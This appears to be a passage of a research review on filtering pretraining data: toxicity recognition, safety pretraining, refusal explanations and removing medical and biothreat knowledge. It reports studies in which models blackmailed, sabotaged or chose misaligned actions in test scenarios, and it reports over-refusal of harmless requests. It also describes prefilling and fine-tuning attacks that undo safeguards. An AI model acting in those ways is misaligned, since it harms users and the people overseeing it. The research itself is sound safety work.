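max Eᵢ ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

With three features in two dimensions, this gives the same 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of rarity on a tiny transformer, the type of model behind large language models, with four layers and activations of four numbers. Its training data came from three Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as a feature. That made 12 features in four dimensions, for which the Welch bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The researchers made one chain rarer than the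 other two by varying amounts and trained ten models on each mixture.

Features from the two common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the rare chain were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply toward the level of the others as the researchers added data. Li and colleagues also treat 0.43, a lower bound on the maximum entanglement, as a lower bound on the average. That doesn't follow, but the trend they found doesn't depend on it.

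Research on real language models also connects frequency with cleaner representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. The researchers counted how often each pair of terms occurred together in the training data and tested whether a simple linear function could approximate how the model computes the answer. In OLMo-1B, the approximation worked consistently for relations whose pairs had occurred together about 4,000 times on average. This makes it plausible that a model needs a minimum amount of toxic text to represent toxicity well, but the study covered only facts, and toxicity is a broad judgment about a text, with no fixed pair of terms to count.

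### Adding 4chan to clean web text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with the OLMo-1B design on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive and extreme content. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of 5%. Every model got the same amount of clean text from C4, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the share of 4chan posts rose. The researchers trained two models on each mixture.

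Recognition improved on two measures. First, the researchers showed each model four solved examples and asked it whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. Accuracy rose consistently with the share of 4chan text in the training data. This adds to the fine-tuning experiments because it tests the model's own answers.

For the second measure, the researchers trained a separate toxicity probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They used 8,960 ToxiGen texts with human labels. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan than in the one trained on C4 alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. A gain of about one point is modest for a dataset that is one-quarter 4chan, but the number of heads with unusually accurate probes also grew, and those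 are the heads that matter for steering.

The design leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. The models with more 4chan data also trained on more text. At equal token counts, their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%, so extra toxic text had little effect on general ability. The researchers do not report toxicity detection results at equal token counts. 4chan posts are also informal, and many discuss ethnic and religious groups, as the statements in ToxiGen do. A model could have learned from the style and the subjects as well as from the abuse. Adding an equal quantity of civil forum posts about the same groups would separate these explanations.

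Li and colleagues also tested amounts of toxic text far above normal. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, compared with 0.6% for C4. A developer deciding whether to filter ordinary web text is therefore choosing a toxic share between zero and roughly 5%, which is the low end of the range that Li and colleagues tested. They describe 25% as deliberately exaggerated and do not recommend it.

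### Easier to steer, up to a point

Li and colleagues then suppressed toxicity with inference-time intervention, a form of steering that changes only selected attention heads. As the model wrote, they shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity at one of three strengths. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is Perspective's rating, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts. A lower prediction loss on ordinary web text means less damage to the model.

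| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. Even weak steering made it much less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same prediction loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage of weak steering was smaller, with a toxicity of 20.1 against 24.8.

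The steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, they became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model. Toxicity detection kept improving as the share rose, so the best mixture for steering was not the best for detection. Li and colleagues don't explain why toxicity rose again. One possibility is that more 4chan data made the base model more prone to write abuse, and steering of a fixed strength was too weak to offset this. The researchers regard 10% as specific to their small models and datasets, and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

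Toxic data also helped with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of alignment training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the difference was much smaller, at 39.3 versus 37.6.

It is less clear that a cleaner representation of toxicity caused these gains. Li and colleagues measured entanglement in the toy transformer but not in OLMo. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's prediction loss by 0.61, against 0.28 for the clean model, although steering should do less collateral damage if toxicity is less entangled. This comparison may be unfair, because the same nominal strength may move the two models' activations by different distances. At similar losses, the 4chan model was clearly less toxic, so it had a real practical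 advantage by this measure.

Perspective often misses coded abuse, so these scores would also improve if steering only moved the 4chan model from open insults to coded ones. Human raters might catch the change, but Li and colleagues scored the output only with Perspective. Their recognition labels don't have this problem because people supplied them.

Li and colleagues tested how well their models detected toxicity before steering, but not after it. Testing them after steering would be directly relevant to moderation, because a model could learn to recognize toxicity from 4chan and still give a moderator the wrong answer once a developer has steered it, as in the two-number example. Keeping the toxic data and suppressing toxic output preserves recognition only if the suppression leaves it intact.

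### Would more fine-tuning or a larger model close the gap?

Fine-tuning does not fully repair the loss. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps of 128 labelled examples, and performance still differed depending on how the pretraining data had been filtered. These differences may be larger for a model that answers from a prompt alone. Longpre and colleagues suspect that results with and without fine-tuning would be strongly correlated, but they did not test this. None of these studies compared a probe, a prompted answer and a fine-tuned classifier on the same filtered models, so it is unknown how much of the loss fine-tuning repairs.

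The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and there are reasons to expect filtering to do either more or less damage to larger ones. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-1B needed about 4,000 joint occurrences to form a reliable linear representation, while OLMo-7B needed only about 1,000. If toxicity works the same way, a large model could learn to recognize it from the toxic text that a filter misses, and a filter will miss a good deal in a corpus of trillions of tokens. They caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

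A different experiment by Longpre and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained models on web text from different years and tested them on tasks from other years. Each year of mismatch lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 0.41 points on average, even after fine-tuning on data from the right period. The score of a 20-million-parameter model fell by only 0.08. The larger model evidently made more use of details in its training data, so its score fell more when the relevant details were missing.

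Recent work has not settled this question, partly because studies of cleaner training data often don't test whether models can recognize toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites toxic passages instead of deleting them, to keep their meaning. It evaluates models fine-tuned on the rewritten text for toxic output, language modelling and general knowledge. A natural further test would be whether those models can still recognize the original passages as toxic.

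The closest follow-up is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added rewritten harmful documents, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Some rewrites kept the facts and explained why they were dangerous, while others turned the content into requests and refusals. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a special marker into harmful documents.

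Sam and colleagues then trained linear probes on the final layer to separate safe from harmful web text, using labels from another language model. The earlier the reworked material entered training, the better the probes separated the two. The effect was clearest with the marker, as expected, since the marker is practically a label. An earlier start also meant more of the material in total, so the improvement could be due to timing, quantity or both. But the result matches the main finding of the 4chan experiment, that a model trained on more text about harmful subjects represents them more distinctly. It also suggests that a developer may be able to get some of that benefit by training the model on text that explains the harm instead of on the original abuse.

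## Can a model trained only on safe text refuse harmful requests and explain why?

A model trained on only the safest web text can learn to refuse harmful requests, but later training weakens its refusals more than those of a model also trained on text about harm. The main evidence comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which tested several ways of replacing harmful text with text that explains the harm. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a model trained only on safe text can explain its refusals correctly.

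### Scoring and rewriting the web

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. They scored web documents for safety from 0 to 5:

- 0: nothing unsafe
- 1: mild profanity or a passing mention of alcohol
- 2: minor insults, or brief mentions of politics, religion or controversial topics
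- 3: stereotypes, moderate violence or non-graphic sexual content
- 4: slurs, extremist beliefs or encouragement of self-harm
- 5: hate speech, threats or instructions for crimes

The researchers scored each document with two classifiers and used the higher score to avoid missing unsafe text. Most web documents still scored 0, but a page about harm could score higher even if it documented the harm responsibly. One page they treated as unsafe showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. A model trained only on documents that scored 0 misses much of the discussion of harm as well as the abuse.

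The researchers used language models to turn the unsafe documents into new training text:

- **Rewritten documents.** Documents with scores of 1 to 3 became podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations between parents and children, and so on. The instructions were to keep the main ideas, explain why they are sensitive and make every sentence safe to read on its own.
- **Refusal dialogues.** Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. The assistant politely refuses, briefly explains the problem and may suggest an alternative.
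- **Moral education.** The refusal dialogues became articles that teach the principle behind each refusal.

In the rewritten postcard page, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The opening of the conversation leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenir trade. Coded abuse is also hard to quote because every sentence must be safe on its own. A model trained on this kind of text could learn that antisemitism is harmful without learning that "cosmopolitan" can mean Jewish.

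### Refusals after training on mathematics

The researchers then trained the models to follow instructions, using data that included harmful requests and refusals. After this safety tuning, models with and without the special pretraining data refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared after one more round of training on a set of school mathematics problems, since even harmless training like this can weaken a model's refusals.

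| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance rate after mathematics | Average score on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All documents, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The model pretrained on only the safest documents complied with harmful requests more often than the one pretrained on everything. Their benchmark averages were almost the same, so weaker general ability does not by itself explain the difference. Maini and colleagues argue that the first model had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. It lacked this exposure only in pretraining, because its safety tuning included harmful requests.

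Each addition then lowered the compliance rate. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but its figures show that this step produced the smallest drop, at 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusal dialogues. The researchers made the additions in a fixed order, so the figures don't show what each would do alone.

These results also don't show whether any model understood its refusals. Another language model judged, yes or no, whether each answer carried out the harmful request, and it was instructed not to count answers that only discussed or analyzed the harm. A curt refusal, a careful explanation and an irrelevant reply would therefore all count as safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that their training improved the model's ability to understand why a request is unsafe, but a compliance rate doesn't measure that. Their test on 300 harmless requests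 that sound harmful is a little more informative. The safety-pretrained models were no less helpful on these, which suggests they had not just learned to refuse more often.

### The harmfulness tag

The researchers also inserted a special token, called a tag, at random positions in unsafe passages but never in safe ones. The tags took up about 5% of the positions. A model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag works as a running estimate of whether the text is harmful.

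A search procedure called SafeBeam uses this estimate while the model writes. It tracks several possible continuations, discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, and then keeps the most probable of the rest. With the tag and SafeBeam added to the other ingredients, the compliance rate after mathematics training was about 8%. When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

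As with ToxEdit's detector, this suppression depends on recognizing harmful text. Tagging also requires harmful passages, so this part of the recipe does not use only safe text.

The finished model, SafeLM, has limited protection against deliberate attacks. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that after they fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% when they used SafeBeam.

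### Exposure to harm or good examples?

The models in the table may have complied less because they had seen more good responses, not because they had learned more about harm. All the text that Maini and colleagues added contained examples of good behavior: parents explaining racism with care, assistants refusing, and articles about ethics. The refusal dialogues also gave the models direct practice for the test.

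The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% looks like better evidence for exposure, because the researchers only removed text at that step. But their filter also removed responsible discussion of harm, such as the postcard page, so the model lost good examples too. A cleaner experiment would train one model with added neutral descriptions of harm and another with added examples of good conduct unrelated to harm.

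Examples of good behavior did have a large effect in a different setting. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text about AI systems. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well lowered it to 9%, although the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Removing the discussion and adding the documents worked about as well as adding the documents alone.

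These results support the objection, but they concern how an AI system should behave. A model could choose well in these scenarios without being able to recognize a slur. One result also counts against the objection. Adding stories about misaligned AI to the training data initially made a model choose the misaligned action more often, 51% of the time. But after the same alignment training, it did so less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a behavior easier to target later, which resembles the finding from the 4chan experiment. Other ways of adding such stories caused lasting increases in misaligned choices.

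The timing experiment by Sam and colleagues also suggests that safety depends on more than the number of good examples. Before safety tuning, their model trained only on safe text was the least safe. But under ordinary text generation, models that first saw the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training, and so saw fewer good examples, were safer than the one that saw it from the start.

Rewriting harmful text can also work less well than filtering it out when the danger lies in a fact. Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where a request is harmful if it asks for a drug that causes a dangerous outcome. All their small models refused such requests when asked directly, even those whose pretraining data contained no harmful text by this definition. But when the researchers supplied the first words of an answer, an attack called prefilling, the model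 trained on filtered data gave harmful answers in 30.6% of cases and the model trained on rewritten data did so in 43.0%. After further training on harmless data, these rates rose to 43.2% and 62.0%.

The filtered model could still work backwards from safe statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure". The rewritten text probably made this easier, because it described the outcome as dangerous but kept the link to the drug. *Safety Pretraining* found the opposite, perhaps because knowing a dangerous fact differs from tending to comply.

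### What a refusal contains

Suppose a user asks for a joke about "cosmopolitan bankers". A model can refuse with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" without understanding the request. Identifying the request as antisemitic shows more understanding. To explain why it is antisemitic, the model has to say that "cosmopolitan" is code for Jews and that the joke relies on a stereotype about Jews and money. A model that refuses because jokes about people's jobs can be hurtful has made the right decision but missed the antisemitism.

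Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what happens when developers teach models to refuse with stock phrases, with reasons or with both. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the refusals. They then measured how often each model answered harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

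| Refusals in the training data | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason in general terms | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The models trained only on reasons distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better than the model trained on both parts, but each answered slightly more of the harmful requests on at least one of the two tests. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both parts refused and warned about potential harm, while a model trained only on reasons explained how to do it.

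Stock phrases seem to make a model refuse more harmless requests by tying refusals to particular words. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added a stock phrase only to refusals of requests containing the word "shoot". The share of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for "kill" fell only from 82% to 80%. Even beginning every reason with "Thank you for asking!" lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 71% to 44%, so part of the problem is using a fixed opening, regardless of its wording.

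These experiments require a model to tell dangerous requests from similar harmless ones, so they test whether it identifies harm but not whether the reasons it gives are correct.

### Does training on reasons generalize better?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compared training a model on examples of good behavior with training it on the reasons for that behavior. The tests used fictional scenarios in which an AI system could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

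The researchers then added instructions about values such as honesty and respect for human decisions, generated new responses, and removed the instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new ones. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well. These conversations resembled the test much less, but the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training on examples close to the test, by contrast, can remove the measured problem without fixing similar problems elsewhere.

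Anthropic offers a possible explanation in its work on model spec midtraining, which teaches a model the principles behind its intended behavior before showing it examples. Examples alone don't settle which principle the model should learn. For instance, refusing to explain bomb-making is consistent with both "do not help people hurt others" and "refuse anything that mentions bombs". Stating the reason helps rule out the cruder principle.

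The responses with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. In the advice experiment, the misalignment rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote the responses to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. That step could have improved both the advice and the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues also measured actions in invented dilemmas, not the accuracy of refusal explanations. Their results are good evidence that reasons can improve behavior, but they don't show whether a model that has read only safe text could give the right reasons.

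### Testing the explanation itself

Some studies come closer to answering this question by testing recognition directly or examining the reasons models give. Li, Tang and colleagues inserted verdicts into pretraining text every few sentences, labeling each segment as safe or as a type of unsafe content, such as violent. Models trained this way caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% when the verdicts appeared only in later fine-tuning, but precision fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. Adding verdicts during pretraining therefore improved identification, but a label such as "violent" does not explain why a particular response is dangerous.

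Most current models give reasons when they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the refusals. About 70% appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. The study did not assess whether the reasons were accurate, so a refusal that wrongly called a legal act illegal would still count as an appeal to ethics, harm or the law.

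A correct refusal is weak evidence that a model can correctly explain it. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro et al., 2025) tested more than 30 models on questions they should decline to answer because the supplied documents were flawed, and found that detecting a flaw and identifying its type were separable skills. A model can also reason well and still refuse when it shouldn't. In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026), models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or otherwise indefensible rules, although they discussed the case against the rule in 57.5% of their responses.

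*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) has the closest thing to a test of explanations after suppression, but it is a single example. The researchers edited a model so that it stopped refusing, then asked it which of five requests it should accept. It still rejected a request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, but the reason it gave was that the question was factual rather than creative. The edit targeted refusal, not knowledge of harm, and one answer cannot show how often such explanations fail.

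A direct test would be to ask the five models in the *Safety Pretraining* table why particular requests are harmful, and have people grade the answers. The test should include coded requests such as the joke about "cosmopolitan bankers", for which a general warning about offensive jokes would not count as a correct answer.

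## Does removing dangerous scientific knowledge have the same effect as removing toxic text?

Removing a scientific subject from the training data seems to harm recognition less than removing toxic text, at least when a model only has to recognize the subject as a whole. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models to have almost no medical knowledge. The models could still tell medical text from other text, and one type learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on unfiltered data. But small versions of these models had trouble telling one medical topic from another.

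### Removing documents and removing words

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show measurable skill at anything dangerous. They wanted the models to be bad at medicine but still good at neighboring subjects such as biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology as medicine, but not public health, psychology or health policy.

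They compared three ways of filtering a large collection of educational web pages. Suppose a page about farming contains the sentence "He drove home and took amoxicillin for an ear infection."

- Document filtering keeps or drops the whole page, depending on whether a classifier considers it medical.
- Loss masking keeps the sentence but does not train the model to predict the medical words, such as "amoxicillin".
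- Token removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Loss masking changes the training loss to

L = −Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The medical tokens no longer serve as targets, but they still serve as context for later tokens. Token removal ends both uses.

Document filtering is imprecise. The document classifier labeled 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so dropping the pages also removed a lot of harmless text. About 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token, so many medical words stayed in the training data. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an older model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English pages.

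To label individual tokens for filtering, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the same tool that Goyal and colleagues used to find toxic features. They identified about 600 medical features in a Google model and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels. It had an F1 of 0.894 on web pages.

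### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford measure the damage as a slowdown, C / C₀, where C is the compute used to train a filtered model and C₀ is the smaller amount they estimate an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. It grew with model size because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones as both got larger.

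Loss on medical text is a slightly unfair measure, because loss masking directly stops a model from learning to predict that text. But the largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a small drop in biology after token filtering.

The models also lost the ability to discuss medicine. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. A model trained with token removal described botulism as the formation of a new cell. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three kinds of filtered model talked about low temperatures, evidently because that was the only sense of "cold" they had learned well. Each answer was grammatical and had the usual form of health advice.

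### Recognizing medicine without knowing any

To test recognition, Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model's activations to label tokens as medical or not. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate than probes on the unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also tested behavior. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer ordinary requests normally, then tested them on new examples of both. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, described below, on models with 61 million parameters.

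| Filtering method | Refusing new health questions | Refusing ordinary requests | Telling medical topics apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Slightly more often than ordinary requests | Far too often | About as well as unfiltered |
| Loss masking | Slightly less often than unfiltered | Rarely | Much worse |
| Token removal | About twice as often as unfiltered | No notable increase | Much worse |

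Token removal gave the best control over refusals, even though these models had never seen a medical word in pretraining. The model trained on filtered documents did not properly learn which requests to refuse, and it refused many ordinary ones. This failure depended partly on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions.

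### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford think the models learned to distinguish words they had been trained on from words they had not. After token removal, a question about amoxicillin contains a word that never appeared in pretraining. A model can learn to refuse questions with unseen words, even if it has learned nothing about what amoxicillin is. Document filtering makes this harder because medical words still appear here and there in the remaining documents, so they are partly familiar to the model.

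The same account explains why filtering toxic text has the opposite effect. Toxic text consists mostly of words that also occur in harmless text. A model trained without antisemitic forums has still seen "cosmopolitan" in travel articles and restaurant reviews, so the word looks familiar in a hateful post. To recognize the hate, the model must know what the word means in that context, but the filter has removed the examples it would learn this from. KLASP, the Stormfront abbreviation, might behave more like a medical term. Few ordinary pages contain it, so a filtered model could learn to flag it as unfamiliar without knowing that it refers to the Klan.

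The refusal experiment doesn't show whether the model recognized medicine or simply refused anything unfamiliar, because the ordinary requests concerned subjects it had read about. Adding questions about another subject missing from the training data, such as an obscure board game, would separate the two explanations. If the model refused those as well, it would have learned to recognize unfamiliar subjects.

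Rathi and Radford tested one prediction of their account. If filtered models recognize medicine only as unfamiliar material, they should struggle to tell one kind of medicine from another. They trained probes to separate medical papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Probes on token-filtered models were much less accurate at this than probes on the unfiltered model, but about as accurate at distinguishing each topic from non-medical text. Document filtering did not cause this loss, perhaps because the models still learned something from the remaining pages about how medical words relate.

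The researchers ran this test only on their smallest models. The gap in recognizing medicine as a whole closed as the models got larger, and the gap between topics may close too. But a larger model cannot learn the meaning of a word that the filter always removes, so it would have to rely on clues in the surrounding text.

### Refusing a field and judging a question

Coarse recognition means recognizing that a question belongs to a field, while fine recognition means telling dangerous questions within that field from legitimate ones. Suppose a developer removes microbiology from a model's training data, token by token, and users then ask the model three questions. *Bacillus subtilis* is a common soil bacterium that people use to ferment soybeans, and *Bacillus anthracis* causes anthrax. As in the earlier example, each activation has only two numbers, and all the numbers are made up.

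| Question | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| How do I grow tomatoes? | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| How do I grow *Bacillus subtilis*? | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| How do I grow *Bacillus anthracis*? | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

In both models, the first number separates the bacteria from the tomatoes. A developer who wants to refuse all of microbiology can therefore use the rule "refuse if the first number is above 1" equally well in either model.

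Suppose the developer wants to refuse only the anthrax question. In the unfiltered model, the developer can do this by applying the same threshold to the second number. In the filtered model, the two bacteria have identical activations because both names are unfamiliar words in the same sentence. No classifier, linear or otherwise, can separate them, so the model must refuse both questions or answer both.

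How much usefulness the model loses depends on how rare the dangerous questions are. If 10 of 1,000 microbiology questions are dangerous and the model refuses all 1,000, its recall is 100% but its precision is 1%, which gives an F1 of 0.02. This may not matter to the developer of a customer service chatbot that doesn't need to discuss bacteria, but a biosafety officer who wants help screening laboratory requests would find the model useless.

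A filtered model could probably tell "How do I protect myself from this bacterium?" from "How do I infect someone with this bacterium?" because the questions differ in ordinary words. It would do worst when the danger lies in a technical detail, which is also when a reviewer without specialist training most needs help.

### Removing biothreat knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training documents to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. This knowledge is much more directly dangerous than toxic text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, first on general web text and then on a mixture with more science and instructions.

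Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from relevant papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. In the second stage, a trained classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

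The list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a mixed test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter used only this list and removed every document it flagged. Their weak filter also removed every flagged document from the general web text, but in the final mixture it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

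They measured biothreat knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons. The researchers dropped about 32% of the questions because three other models all picked the right answer without seeing the question. In a second version of the test, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each of the four answers separately, without showing it the options side by side. Guessing gives 25% on every test in the table.

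| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General academic knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answers were scored separately. When the options were shown together, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They may have used general biology or test-taking tricks to rule out some options, so these scores don't show that they knew the facts.

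*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic with a similar filter, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered the model's accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its advantage over guessing. At the threshold the researchers chose, the filter caused no significant loss on ordinary science, mathematics, prose or code.

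Chen and colleagues had trouble deciding what to remove. Their most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which had an F1 of 0.96 on test documents, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. They instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model with an F1 of 0.94. When they used Sonnet to check the documents that the small model flagged, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents they used to compare the classifiers.

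All these filters depend on another model that can recognize the dangerous material. In one of its methods, Anthropic trained a model on weapons documents and flagged any text that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. A developer who needs such a model to filter the data could also use it for moderation.

Neither team tested whether its filtered models could recognize a dangerous question. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or refuse, so their results concern only what the models know. Rathi and Radford's refusal test suggests that such models might still recognize dangerous questions, at least coarsely, but O'Brien and colleagues used document filtering, which led to the worst refusals in that test.

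### Putting the knowledge back

A model that lacks a fact can often use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text, prevented this. But no defense worked when the researchers both trained the models further on biothreat papers and included the abstract in the prompt.

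This weakness could be useful for recognition. A biosafety officer could give a filtered model a list of dangerous organisms and ask it to check requests against the list, just as a few example posts helped Llama-3.3 define Incels slang. The model would still miss any danger not on the list. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this use.

Retraining can also restore knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues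 expect the documents to be harder to obtain than the computing, since creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000.

Maiwald and colleagues studied the same question in models that read protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral sequences, and this gap grew with model size, but they were about as good at other proteins. Training on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance, which anyone with the sequences could do for about $80 on the largest model.

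Filtering looks even weaker in another experiment. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the removal of medicine with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. It measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With document filtering, the largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. With token removal, it needed 230,000. It needed 2.09 million when the researchers filtered documents and also regularly trained the model, throughout pretraining, to predict medical text badly.

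These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common phrases, long before it can answer questions about disease. The number of tokens needed to restore a filtered model therefore depends heavily on which ability the researchers measure.

### Knowledge and propensities

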